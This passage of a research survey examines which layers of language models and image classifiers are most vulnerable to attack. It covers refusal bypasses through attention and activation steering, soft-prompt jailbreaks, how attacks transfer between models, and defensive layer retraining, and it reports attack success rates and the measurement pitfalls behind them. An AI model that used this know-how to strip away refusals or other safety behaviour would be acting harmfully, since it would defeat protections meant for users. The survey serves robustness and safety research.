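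Spreading a behaviour over many layers might protect it from attacks on a few. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, changed only the input, to draw the model's attention away from the instructions that tell it to refuse. This worked on 36% of requests with Mistral-7B and 30% with LLaMA-3-8B, but only 1% with Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma, the 20 attention heads that attended most to these instructions were spread over 14 layers. In LLaMA, nine of the 20 were in layer 0. Switching off up to 20 of these heads reversed at most one refusal in each model, which suggests that other parts of the network can compensate.

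Srivastava and Panda present the link between spread and resistance as an observation about three models, and their results give reasons for caution. Mistral's top heads were spread over 12 layers, nearly as many as Gemma's, yet Mistral was the easiest of the three to attack. In the layers it targeted, the attack reduced attention to the instructions by 46% in Gemma, compared with 60% in LLaMA and 76% in Mistral. Gemma may therefore have resisted partly because those layers were harder to disturb, and not only because other layers could take over.

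## Do the criteria agree, and do they predict which layer to choose?

Different criteria often rank different layers first, and a criterion that fits the models its developers studied can fail badly on a new one. The clearest evidence of disagreement comes from Labiosa and colleagues, who measured three properties of every layer in the same language models and found that the properties peaked at different depths. But a score that takes little compute has done well at a related task, choosing where to inject a vector that steers a model's behaviour. Such results are hard to judge because the best layer in a sweep usually looks better than it is.

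### Three maps of the same models

Labiosa and colleagues gave five models, with 3.8 to 9 billion weights, school mathematics problems containing typing errors, scanning errors, wrong homophones and similar noise. They wanted to know which layer was responsible when a model solved the clean problem but failed the noisy one. They measured each layer in three ways:

- its cosine divergence between the clean and noisy problems
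- the share of failed problems that the model solved after activation patching, which replaced the layer's noisy hidden state with the clean one
- the change in accuracy on noisy problems after they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, at that layer and its neighbours while the rest of the model stayed frozen

To check the patching, they replaced the hidden states at all layers at once, which should repair nearly every failure. They trusted the results only for models where this repaired at least 80% of failures. Phi-3.5-mini (100%) and Llama-3-8B (90%) passed, while Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B did not.

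In the two models that passed, divergence and patching ranked the layers in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3. The layers where noise moved the hidden state furthest were generally those where restoring it helped least. Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3.

Part of this pattern may come from how patching works when a model generates a long answer. Restoring the whole hidden state at one layer gives every later layer clean input, but during generation the model also uses what each layer stored about the prompt. A patch at layer 25 leaves in place everything the earlier layers stored about the noisy prompt, while a patch at layer 1 leaves almost no noisy information. Recovery could therefore fall as the patched layer gets deeper, even if no layer played a special role.

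The correlations are also less certain than they look. Labiosa and colleagues report a probability below 0.001 that chance would produce correlations this strong, but they also estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers, because neighbouring layers have similar scores. Five independent values have 120 possible orders, so even a perfect reversal would have a probability of about 0.008 by chance. The correlations between divergence and repair were weaker, at −0.55 in Phi-3.5 and +0.63 in Llama-3, and the uncertainty range for each included zero.

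The noise was random rather than adversarial. An attacker chooses changes for the damage they do, so their effects may build up at different layers than the effects of typing errors. The study therefore shows that three reasonable criteria can disagree, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, would identify the best layer to attack.

### Restoring is different from repairing

Labiosa and colleagues tested whether patching shows where to repair a model by training adapters on one group of layers at a time. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on noisy problems for the three models whose results they considered usable.

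| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5 to 9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10 to 14 (Qwen: 8 to 11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not in this sweep |
| 15 to 19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20 to 24 (Qwen: 20 to 23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27 to 31 (Qwen: 24 to 27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Adapters in the early layers, where patching had worked best, made the models worse. Labiosa and colleagues attribute this to what they call cascade disruption. Patching inserts the exact clean hidden state for one problem, but an adapter applies a learned correction to every input, and all the later layers receive the altered result. When the researchers ran the adapted models on clean problems, the hidden states differed from the originals from the adapted layers onward. The total difference was largest for the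 earliest adapters.

This explains why patching can work well at a layer where an adapter does harm, but it doesn't fit the sweep exactly, because the worst adapters were in the middle layers rather than the earliest. In Phi-3.5, adapting layers 10 to 14 did several times as much harm as adapting the layers where patching worked best. Labiosa and colleagues later trained an adapter on layers 10 to 14 of Llama-3, and it was that model's worst, at −12.2 points. Their claim that adapters did the most damage at the layers flagged by the diagnostics is therefore too strong for the layers flagged by patching.

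The pattern also depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions, where the model writes only a short answer, the largest effect in either model tested was −1.8 points. A repair also has to preserve the model's other abilities, which an attacker may not care about. The worst layers for an adapter could even be good ones to attack, though this experiment didn't test that.

### A prediction that failed

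Labiosa and colleagues also tried to predict where adapters would work from two measurements of the frozen model. These were the size of the error's gradient with respect to a layer's attention weights and the weights' effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a weight matrix acts strongly. In the first three models they studied, both measures correlated with the adapters' success, with strengths between 0.54 and 0.75. But the direction of the correlation varied. A larger gradient went with better repair in Phi-3.5 and worse repair in Llama-3 and Mistral.

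They then registered a prediction for Qwen2.5-7B before running its sweep. Based on the two measures, they expected an adapter to work best in layers 8 to 11, but those layers were the worst, at −7.8 points. The average over the six groups of layers in the table was −2.6 points, so a random choice would have done better on average. For Gemma-2-9B, they expected layers 24 to 29 to be best, but the prediction was barely tested because adapters made almost no difference anywhere in that model.

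A scoring error may explain part of the failure. The program that scored the repair results for the first three models cut answers off after 100 tokens and counted unfinished ones as empty, which favoured any adapter that made the model write shorter answers. When the model had room to finish, one Phi-3.5 adapter went from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 3.5. Labiosa and colleagues had therefore fitted the two measures to faulty results. Gradient size may still be useful, but the episode shows how convincing a correlation can look when researchers try four measures on three models and can choose its sign afterwards.

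### Why finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

Researchers who edit facts in language models faced a similar problem earlier. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gets right. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name, such as "Paris", restored the clean activations over a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited the facts with ROME, which changes one layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

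The tracing effect barely predicted where edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for this method, the correlation across facts between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

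These figures may make tracing look a little worse than it is. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably just reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. Edits can succeed at many layers because they only have to give later layers strong enough evidence for a different answer, and don't have to remove the fact from the layer that stores it.

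Hase and colleagues found that tracing results were more closely related to editing success when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by training the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues could stop Llama-2-7B from refusing by shifting hidden states in its late layers, even though removing those layers had little effect.

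### Disagreement over safety layers

Methods for finding the layers responsible for refusals also give different answers. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier methods and the layers each identifies as critical to safety.

| What the method measures | Layers identified |
|---|---|
| Gradient size at the hidden states, on harmful examples | About the first 20 |
| Changes in weights after injected disturbances | Early in Llama-2-7B, middle and last in Gemma-2-9B, last in Qwen2-7B |
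| Refusals lost when selected units are off | First 10 in Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Cosine divergence between normal and malicious requests, then the effect of rescaling weights | 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Accuracy of a simple classifier on the hidden states | Around 10 |
| Differences in important units between a safe model and a fine-tuned one | 8 to 11 |
| Loss of safety after disturbing parts of the attention blocks | About 0 to 12 |

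Liu and colleagues call the results largely consistent because most of the methods point to early and middle layers. The methods agree only when the ranges are very broad. Twenty layers are nearly two-thirds of a 32-layer model, so a range that wide will overlap with almost any other. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, "the first 10" and "6 to 14" share only four or five layers. The results for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B contradict the general pattern.

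Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether such methods select the same parts of a model when given different harmful requests. They applied four methods to ten collections of requests. For each method, they divided the number of parts it selected for all ten collections by the number it selected for at least one. For the three methods that select individual weights or units, the result was between 0.28 and 0.72 in all but one case, where it was 0.01. Most of these results are far better than chance, since ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have almost nothing in common, but they also show that the selection depends a good deal on the requests.

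The remaining method selects whole layers in two steps. The first compares hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, and gave consistent results on all ten collections. The second rescales the weights to find the exact range, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce its published effect, and they could not identify a single range using three of the collections. The range of 6 to 14 in the table comes from this method, so its exact boundaries are less reliable than its general location.

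Measures of what a layer contributes can also differ from measures of how easily it breaks. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two. They measured contribution with two scores designed for pruning (removing weights a model doesn't need). SNIP estimates how much the error would change without a given weight, and Wanda estimates how much the layer's output would change. They measured fragility by adding noise to one layer's weights or quantising them (storing them with less precision) and recording how much the error on safety examples rose. Layers with higher pruning scores were not consistently more fragile.

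Liu and colleagues then retrained the layers that each score ranked highest. Retraining the layers chosen by the direct measurements gave the lowest or nearly the lowest attack success rate under every disturbance they tried. This comparison favours the direct measurements, because they used noise and quantisation both to choose the layers and to test the result.

### Why the best layer looks better than it is

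Disagreements between sweeps can also arise by chance. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 50% at every layer of a 32-layer model, and researchers test each layer with 100 prompts. The measured rates will vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent results is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the true rate:

$$50\% + 2.07\times\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}} \approx 60\%$$

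The researchers would therefore find a "most vulnerable layer" with a success rate of about 60%, although all the layers are equally vulnerable. If they tested that layer again with new prompts, its rate would usually fall back to about 50%. With 1,000 prompts per layer, the best layer's measured rate would be about 53%.

The bias is small if one layer is much more vulnerable than the rest, because that layer will nearly always come first. It is also smaller if the results for different layers are correlated, as they partly are when researchers test every layer on the same prompts. It is larger when researchers choose among attack strengths as well as layers. With 110 combinations of layer and strength, 50 prompts for each and a true rate of 50% everywhere, the best combination would have a measured rate of about 68%. The same bias could affect the peaks in Gu and colleagues' sweep, which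 used 100 requests per layer.

*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that injecting a vector associated with calm into an AI agent working on security challenges would help most near layer 21. Instead, the average benefit was positive at all five layers tested from 12 to 24, but the uncertainty ranges included zero. The largest gain, at layer 15, was 3.4 percentage points after three runs and 2.3 after ten. If the ten runs include the first three, the other seven averaged about 1.8.

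Researchers may also choose a layer because it shows the effect they want to study. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* kept layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B rather than layer 34 because the model recovered more often from vectors injected at layer 22. The recovery rate at that layer therefore probably overstates how common recovery is in the model as a whole.

### What a fair test needs

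A fair test of a criterion would work as follows:

1. Researchers fix the criterion before they see any attack results for the model, including whether a high or a low score marks a vulnerable layer.
2. They divide the prompts into three sets, and use one to compute the criterion, another to choose the layer and attack strength, and the third to report the result.
3. They give every layer the same budget, meaning the same relative size of change and the same number of attempts.
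4. They compare the chosen layer with random layers and with the winner of a full sweep.

They can then report the share of the possible gain that the criterion achieved:

$$\frac{A_{\text{chosen}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

$A$ is the success rate on the third set of prompts, measured separately for an attack on the layer chosen using the criterion, for no attack, and for an attack on the layer that did best in the sweep.

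Comparing a criterion with random choice matters because many neighboring layers are often nearly as vulnerable as the best one. Suppose 12 of 22 layers give 90% of the best possible gain and the other 10 give nothing. Three layers picked at random will include at least one of the good ones 92% of the time. If the best of three layers chosen by a criterion gives 90% of the possible gain, the criterion has done no better than most random picks.

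### How close have researchers come to this standard?

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, met most of these conditions in a study of steering. They took a model's hidden states for responses that showed a behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, and for responses that did not. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector, which they added to the hidden state at one layer. To rank the layers, they placed every hidden state along the line between the two averages and computed

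$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two groups and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. A high score means that the groups are far apart compared with the spread within each. Computing it needs no extra runs, because the steering vector requires the same hidden states.

Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours in three models. They chose the layer on one set of prompts and reported the result on another. A full sweep of 22 layers at five strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, testing only the layer with the highest $d'$ took five runs and achieved a median of 83% of the possible gain. Testing the top three layers and keeping the best took 15 runs and achieved 97%.

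When the models wrote full answers, the results depended on how the researchers built the steering vector. The median for the top layer was 89% when they averaged over all the tokens of a response, but only 33% when they used the last token. Steering at the top layer also failed in some cases on the multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the hallucination rate from 36% to only 48%, compared with 80% at the best layer in the sweep, and it lowered the sycophancy rate from 86% to 82%.

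Hundia and colleagues don't report how well random layers would have done. They also left out the first ten layers, which earlier work had found less responsive, so random choices from the rest might have done fairly well. None of the five behaviours was refusal. Even so, $d'$ worked better than the measures that failed on Qwen2.5-7B, plausibly because it measures separation along the same direction, and at the same layer, as the later injection. Gradient size and weight rank were used to predict the effect of training new weights, which is a very different operation.

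*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that the layer of Gemma-2-2B where a simple classifier best distinguished preferred replies from rejected ones was also the best layer to steer. But the sweep covered only four layers, so a random guess would have had a one-in-four chance of being right.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) include a random baseline in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, though for individual weights rather than layers. They ranked a model's weights using one collection of harmful requests, added noise to the highest-ranked weights, and measured attack success on two other collections. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding noise to a random 1% of the weights raised the success rate on one of these two collections only from 15.3% to 15.6%. Adding noise to the top 1% raised it to between 28.5% and 37.6% with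 four existing criteria, and to 59.1% with their own.

One criterion ranks weights by the gradient of a safety score multiplied by the typical spread of the weights. The top-ranked weights were mostly in the middle layers of ordinary models, but mostly in the late layers of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. A stricter baseline would use random weights from the same layers and blocks, to show how much of the criterion's advantage comes from location alone.

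### When is a criterion worth using?

If testing a layer takes little compute, testing every layer is usually better than choosing one by a criterion. Injecting a ready-made vector at each of 32 layers with 100 prompts requires generating 3,200 replies and measures success directly.

Compute use rises quickly when every layer needs its own training or search. Labiosa and colleagues' experiments took about 900 GPU-hours in total, and Tsymboi and colleagues' layerwise search for trigger words also took a lot of compute. A score that uses only saved hidden states is therefore attractive. $d'$ is one such score, and *TopoSteer* (2026) describes another, based on how the differences between pairs of hidden states are arranged.

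Running a sweep in two stages can also reduce the number of layer and strength combinations to test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first tested every layer at two strengths, then tested nine layers around the best one at nine strengths. In a 32-layer model, this would take about 145 combinations instead of the 288 needed to test every layer at nine strengths. The method works well if vulnerability changes smoothly with depth, but it could miss a narrow peak outside the nine layers.

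Researchers can also use a score to shortlist layers and then test them. In the least reliable setting that Hundia and colleagues studied, testing the top three layers instead of relying on the top-ranked one raised the median share of the possible gain from 33% to 90%, but required ten more runs.

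## Does an attack aimed at one model's layer work on another model?

An attack aimed at one model's layer often works on other models if the attacker changes only the input, but usually fails if the attacker changes the hidden state directly. This explains why published findings seem to conflict. Huang, Inkawhich and their colleagues changed only the pictures, using a middle layer to decide how, and found that these pictures were better at fooling other classifiers. Gupta and colleagues added vectors to the hidden states themselves, and concluded in 2025 that attacks on a model's representations do not transfer.

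An attacker might also reuse the choice of layer rather than the attack itself, for example by targeting the middle layers of every model because they were the weakest in one. There is much less evidence on whether this works.

### Two networks that agree on every input

Gupta and colleagues start with a network that computes a score $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the hidden state and $w$ the weights that turn it into a score. They then build a second network by choosing any invertible matrix $Q$ and setting

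$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

When the second network computes its score, $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel, so the two networks give the same score for every input even though their hidden states differ.

If the attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, both networks' scores therefore change by the same amount. This is true however the attacker found $\delta$, even by targeting a hidden layer. The resulting change inside the second network points in a different direction than in the first, but the second network computed it from the new input, so its later weights convert it into the same change in score.

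If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to each network's hidden state, the first score changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, which can be very different. Suppose the first network's hidden state is $(3, 1)$ and its score is the first number. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, $(1, 3)$, and its score is the second number. If a change to the input lowers the stored 3 to −1, the hidden states become $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and both scores fall to −1. But adding $(-4, 0)$ to both hidden states gives $(-1, 1)$ and $(-3, 3)$, so the first score falls to −1 while the second stays at 3.

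To estimate how much harm usually carries over, Gupta and colleagues assume that $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. For a given length, the most harmful vector to inject into the first network points along $w$. The harm to the second network, divided by the harm to the first, is then

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy $Qw$. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so $R$ is usually close to zero. If the hidden state has $H$ entries, the average size of $R$ is about

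$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H = 4{,}096$, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this is about 0.012. An injection that lowers the first network's score by 10 would typically change the second's by about 0.12, and half the time it would raise it.

Gupta and colleagues write that the harm carried over to another model falls exponentially as the hidden state gets wider, but their formulas show this only for the chance of a large effect. With 4,096 entries in the hidden state, the chance that at least a tenth of the harm carries over is below three in a billion. The average harm carried over falls much more slowly, halving only when the number of entries quadruples.

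The argument explains why changing the input and changing the hidden state can have such different results, but not why targeting a middle layer helps. If two networks agree on every input, every input attack transfers perfectly, so no target layer has an advantage. ILA's benefit must come from differences in what real networks compute, which the argument leaves out.

### Tests on image classifiers and language models

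Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They took 20 pictures from one category and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them all to another chosen category. Perturbations added to the pictures worked about as well or slightly worse on the other networks than on those used to build them. Perturbations injected at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9 were much less successful on other networks, and only those at layer 1 occasionally transferred a little.

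Allowing a larger perturbation made the injection stronger on the original model but didn't help it transfer. Building the injection on three, five or seven models at once didn't help it transfer either. Gupta and colleagues suggest that layer 1 was a partial exception because the models' hidden states had not yet diverged as much there. However, they used the same size limits at all four layers, and the same limit can allow a larger relative change at one layer than at another.

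Huang and colleagues had also attacked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Their altered pictures transferred best to other models when the attack targeted the third of the ResNet18's four groups of blocks. Those other models had different architectures, which should have made transfer harder. So a layer can be a good target for a transferable input attack even in a kind of network where injected vectors hardly transfer.

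For language models, Gupta and colleagues tested transfer using soft prompts of 80 vectors, optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests. A soft prompt works unchanged only on models with the same hidden-state width, so they divided eight models into three groups by width and tested transfer within each group. Even soft prompts that worked well on the original model had almost no effect on the others. However, the optimisation was unstable and often produced soft prompts that were weak even on the original model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their conclusions.

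By contrast, soft prompts consistently transferred between closely related models, often with no loss of success. In this test, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights was fine-tuned on three datasets for up to 800 steps, with copies saved along the way, which gave 13 models.

They then compared the models' hidden states for the same texts. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned models but below 0.05 for independently developed ones. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned pairs, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. This is expected because CKA ignores rotation and reflection. It would give the two networks in the proof a score of 1 whenever $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, so it can't show whether a vector copied from one model will work in another.

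### Pictures given to language models

In 2024, Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. both failed to find images that bypassed refusals in one vision-language model and also worked on others. In many of these models, a projector converts the image encoder's output into vectors that the language model can use. Gupta et al. argue that images behave like changes to the hidden state, because each model's projector converts them in its own way.

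The researchers tested whether attacks transfer between 16 models with different combinations of encoder and language model. Text attacks built on two models at a time had success rates between 0% and 100% on the other 14. The attacks seemed to transfer better between models with related language models, while sharing an encoder made little difference. The researchers then bypassed the encoder and projector by optimising the projector's output vectors directly, and these attacks also transferred.

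The second result supports the idea that projectors get in the way, but it fits poorly with the idea that hidden states must be similar for an attack to transfer. Gupta and colleagues compared the projectors' outputs for ordinary pictures and found no pair of models with similar vectors. The hidden states became similar only by the last layer, in models built on the same language model. Transfer may not require similar hidden states for ordinary pictures. The proof depends on whether the models' later weights respond to the injected vector in the same way. Models built on the same language model could meet this condition even if their projectors place pictures in different parts of the space.

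Calling an altered picture a hidden-state attack also stretches the definition, because the attacker changes pixels, which are an input. The proof shows that input changes transfer perfectly between networks that give the same output for every input. The failures from 2024 therefore suggest that the models compute different things from the same picture, and not only that they store the results in different coordinates. Nie and colleagues' altered pictures did transfer to commercial models. Gupta and colleagues point out that successful image attacks in other research often had different aims, such as bypassing one particular refusal instead of many, or changed the picture's meaning.

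### Real models are not random rotations of each other

An attacker who knows $Q$ can convert the injected vector for use on the second network. Adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ to the second network's hidden state changes its score by $w\cdot\delta$, the same change that $\delta$ causes in the first. In the example, this means adding $(0, -4)$ instead of $(-4, 0)$.

Researchers have found approximate ways to translate vectors between real models, mostly to steer them for harmless purposes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a linear map between one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The map carried over vectors that change the language the model replies in. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a learned map to move steering vectors from small models to large ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language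 Model Embeddings* (2025) instead derives the map from the vectors that models use to score possible next tokens. With this map, steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights could steer one with 8 billion, usually with effects like those in the original model.

These results show that models can share a good deal of structure even if copying a vector from one to another fails. *PRISM* (2026), which moves vectors between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, states that a direction "cannot simply be copied" and fits a map between the models using harmless inputs. Fitting the map requires access to both models' weights or hidden states, and using it requires control over the victim's computation. Someone with that access could build the attack on the victim directly, so the map adds little.

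In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) found that an attack vector transferred better between datasets when it was restricted to shared directions. They studied models that map networks of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other, into a common space. They built a single vector on one citation network and added it unchanged to the representations of another. An unrestricted vector lowered accuracy by 76% on the first network and by 6% on the second, no more than a random vector would. A vector restricted to 16 shared directions lowered it by 51% and 22%. Both datasets were tested within one model, so the result only indirectly supports using shared directions to transfer attacks between models.

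Gupta and colleagues also did not test middle-layer injections in language models. Their soft prompts enter at the embedding, so the disturbance passes through every layer, and the model can weaken or amplify it. A middle-layer injection acts on features the model has already computed, and separately trained models may share more or less structure there than at the embedding. The failure of soft prompts to transfer makes transfer at middle layers seem unlikely, since the residual stream's coordinates at the embedding carry on into later layers.

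Even soft prompts can keep some of their benefit outside the original model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) took soft prompts that help a vision-language model find objects and tested them on another version of the model. On 18 of 20 datasets, they worked better there than a written description of the same prompt, but most of their benefit did not transfer.

### Input attacks also depend on how similar the models are

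The proof assumes that two models compute exactly the same function. Real models don't, so an input attack may also fail on the second model. The similarity of the models' hidden states may help predict when this happens.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 altered harmful requests on 20 open-weight models. To measure how similar two models were, they found which prompts in a large harmless set each model represented most similarly, then checked how far the two models agreed. Like CKA, this measure is unaffected by rotating a model's representations. The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer.

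Making one model more similar to another through further training also improved transfer. This suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer, although the training also made the models' answers more alike. Angell and colleagues compared hidden states at 80% of each model's depth because that depth predicted transfer best, so the relationship may look somewhat stronger than it would at a depth chosen in advance.

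*AnchorRep* measured similarity between models using CKA at the middle layer. The rank correlation between similarity and transfer was +0.91 within model families but −0.34 between families, where higher similarity went with slightly less transfer. Angell and colleagues analysed pairs within and across families together, so their result may partly reflect related models being both more similar and more vulnerable to the same attacks.

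### Does the best layer's relative depth carry over?

Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers, so layer 16 of 32 is at 0.5. A direct test would find the best relative depth in some models, attack other models at that depth, and compare the results with a full sweep of their layers. None of the refusal sweeps described earlier did this. Most of the evidence comes from steering experiments.

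Layers at similar depths may play similar roles in different models. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that corresponding layers of separately trained models tend to place the same texts close together. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B resembled layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B in this way, and layer 30 resembled layer 40. These matching layers come in the same order in both models, but not always at the same relative depth. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so the first pair lies at relative depths of 0.31 and 0.48.

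Researchers sometimes fix the relative depth in advance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), for example, uses about 0.44 in three model families. It compared layers only by how accurately a concept, such as whether a statement is true, could be read from their hidden states. For each model and concept, that accuracy varied by at most 0.04 (where 1 is perfect) across layers from three-eighths of the depth upward. Almost any layer in that range would therefore seem to carry over to another model, so the result does not help an attacker choose between them.

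*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It steered three models towards particular emotions at roughly matched relative depths. The effect was strong at relative depths between 0.25 and 0.50 in Qwen3-VL, and peaked at 0.50 in InternVL3.5 and 0.41 in Ministral-3. At the default layers, chosen by relative depth, the effect was 28%, 18% and 47% below each model's best. A rough preference for the first half of the network carried over between models, but relying on a preset depth could lose almost half the effect. The ranking of layers also depends on how the injected vectors are scaled at each layer.

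For refusals, the best depth varied more. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) steered models to refuse harmful requests more often. The layer that worked best was layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B (a relative depth of about 0.71), layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B (about 0.31) and layer 8 in Mistral-7B (about 0.25). They tested only three layers in each model, and the best was always the first or last of the three, so an untested layer might have worked better.

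The best layers to steer can differ even between models with the same architecture. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two diffusion language models trained with different measures of error. Steering worked best at layers 5 to 7 in one model. In the other, it shifted the behaviour by 91 percentage points at layers 8 to 10 but only 39 at layers 5 to 7.

When choosing a layer in a new model, looking for a similar point in the model's computation may work better than using the same relative depth. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested every layer of 14 models to find where a vector best made them use analogies. The best layers were consistently near the point where the vector's direction stopped changing quickly from one layer to the next. However, the researchers chose their layers by testing them all, and did not test how well this point alone would have identified a good layer.

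Some apparent differences between models are also noise. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) located the layer with the largest activation-patching effect in each of five models, using two separate sets of test items. In OLMo-2-7B, the peak was at layer 9 on one set and layer 0 on the other. If the peak can move this far within one model, a single sweep of each model's layers is not enough to compare models.

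### Larger and fine-tuned versions

The pattern can also change with model size within a family. Labiosa and colleagues measured how far typing errors and similar noise moved the hidden states in the first and last thirds of each model. In Qwen2.5, the movement in the last third was 1.6 times that in the first third with 1.5 billion weights, 2.9 times with 7 billion and 4.1 times with 14 billion. In Llama, the ratio rose from 2.1 with 1 billion weights to 5.3 with 8 billion. Ranking layers by their movement in a small model would therefore understate how much the late layers move, relative to the early ones, in a larger model. However, the noise was not adversarial, and the same researchers had found that the amount of movement was a poor guide to which layers cause failures.

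The best evidence on fine-tuned versions comes from the attacks in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. The table shows the most vulnerable layer in three models, with its relative depth in brackets. The last column is for the Instruct version after it was trained for 20 steps with injected perturbations and its new weights were averaged with the originals.

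| Model | Base | Instruct | Instruct after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 (0.61) | 9 (0.32) | 7 (0.25) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27 (0.96) | 14 (0.50) | 19 (0.68) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 (0.72) | 17 (0.53) | 14 (0.44) |

The peak was already much earlier in the Instruct versions than in the base versions, and it moved again after the short extra training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averaged model's peak was three layers earlier, even though the average was 90% original weights. Because the peaks are broad, small shifts like this may be due to chance. The extra training was also meant to strengthen the most fragile layers, so ordinary fine-tuning of the same length might move the peak less.

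Closely related models can therefore share coordinates but differ in which layer is most vulnerable. Soft prompts transferred between Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuned models, but those models had changed little from the original. Nobody has shown that soft prompts also transfer between a base model and its Instruct version, where Gu and colleagues found the largest shifts in the peak.

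## Can defenders use the same layer rankings?

Training the layers ranked as vulnerable usually makes a model harder to attack, but training other layers can help nearly as much. Comparing the two also tests the ranking, because if it is correct, training the weakest layers should protect a model better than training the same number of others. Gopal and colleagues made roughly this comparison in image classifiers, but the evidence from language models is less direct.

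### Retraining the critical layers of a classifier

CLAT starts from a partly trained network, usually after 50 epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary adversarial training. It then continues for another 50 epochs as follows:

1. Compute the criticality index of every layer and select the top 5% or so, which is between one and five layers in the networks tested.
2. Freeze all the other layers.
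3. Train the selected layers for ten epochs.
4. Rank the layers again and repeat.

In step 3, the selected layers $S$, with weights $\theta_S$, learn to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,L(F(x),y)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sup_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term is the error on unaltered pictures. The second is the furthest that a permitted change to the picture can move the selected layers' hidden states, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This term penalises all movement, including movement that would not affect the outputs of later layers.

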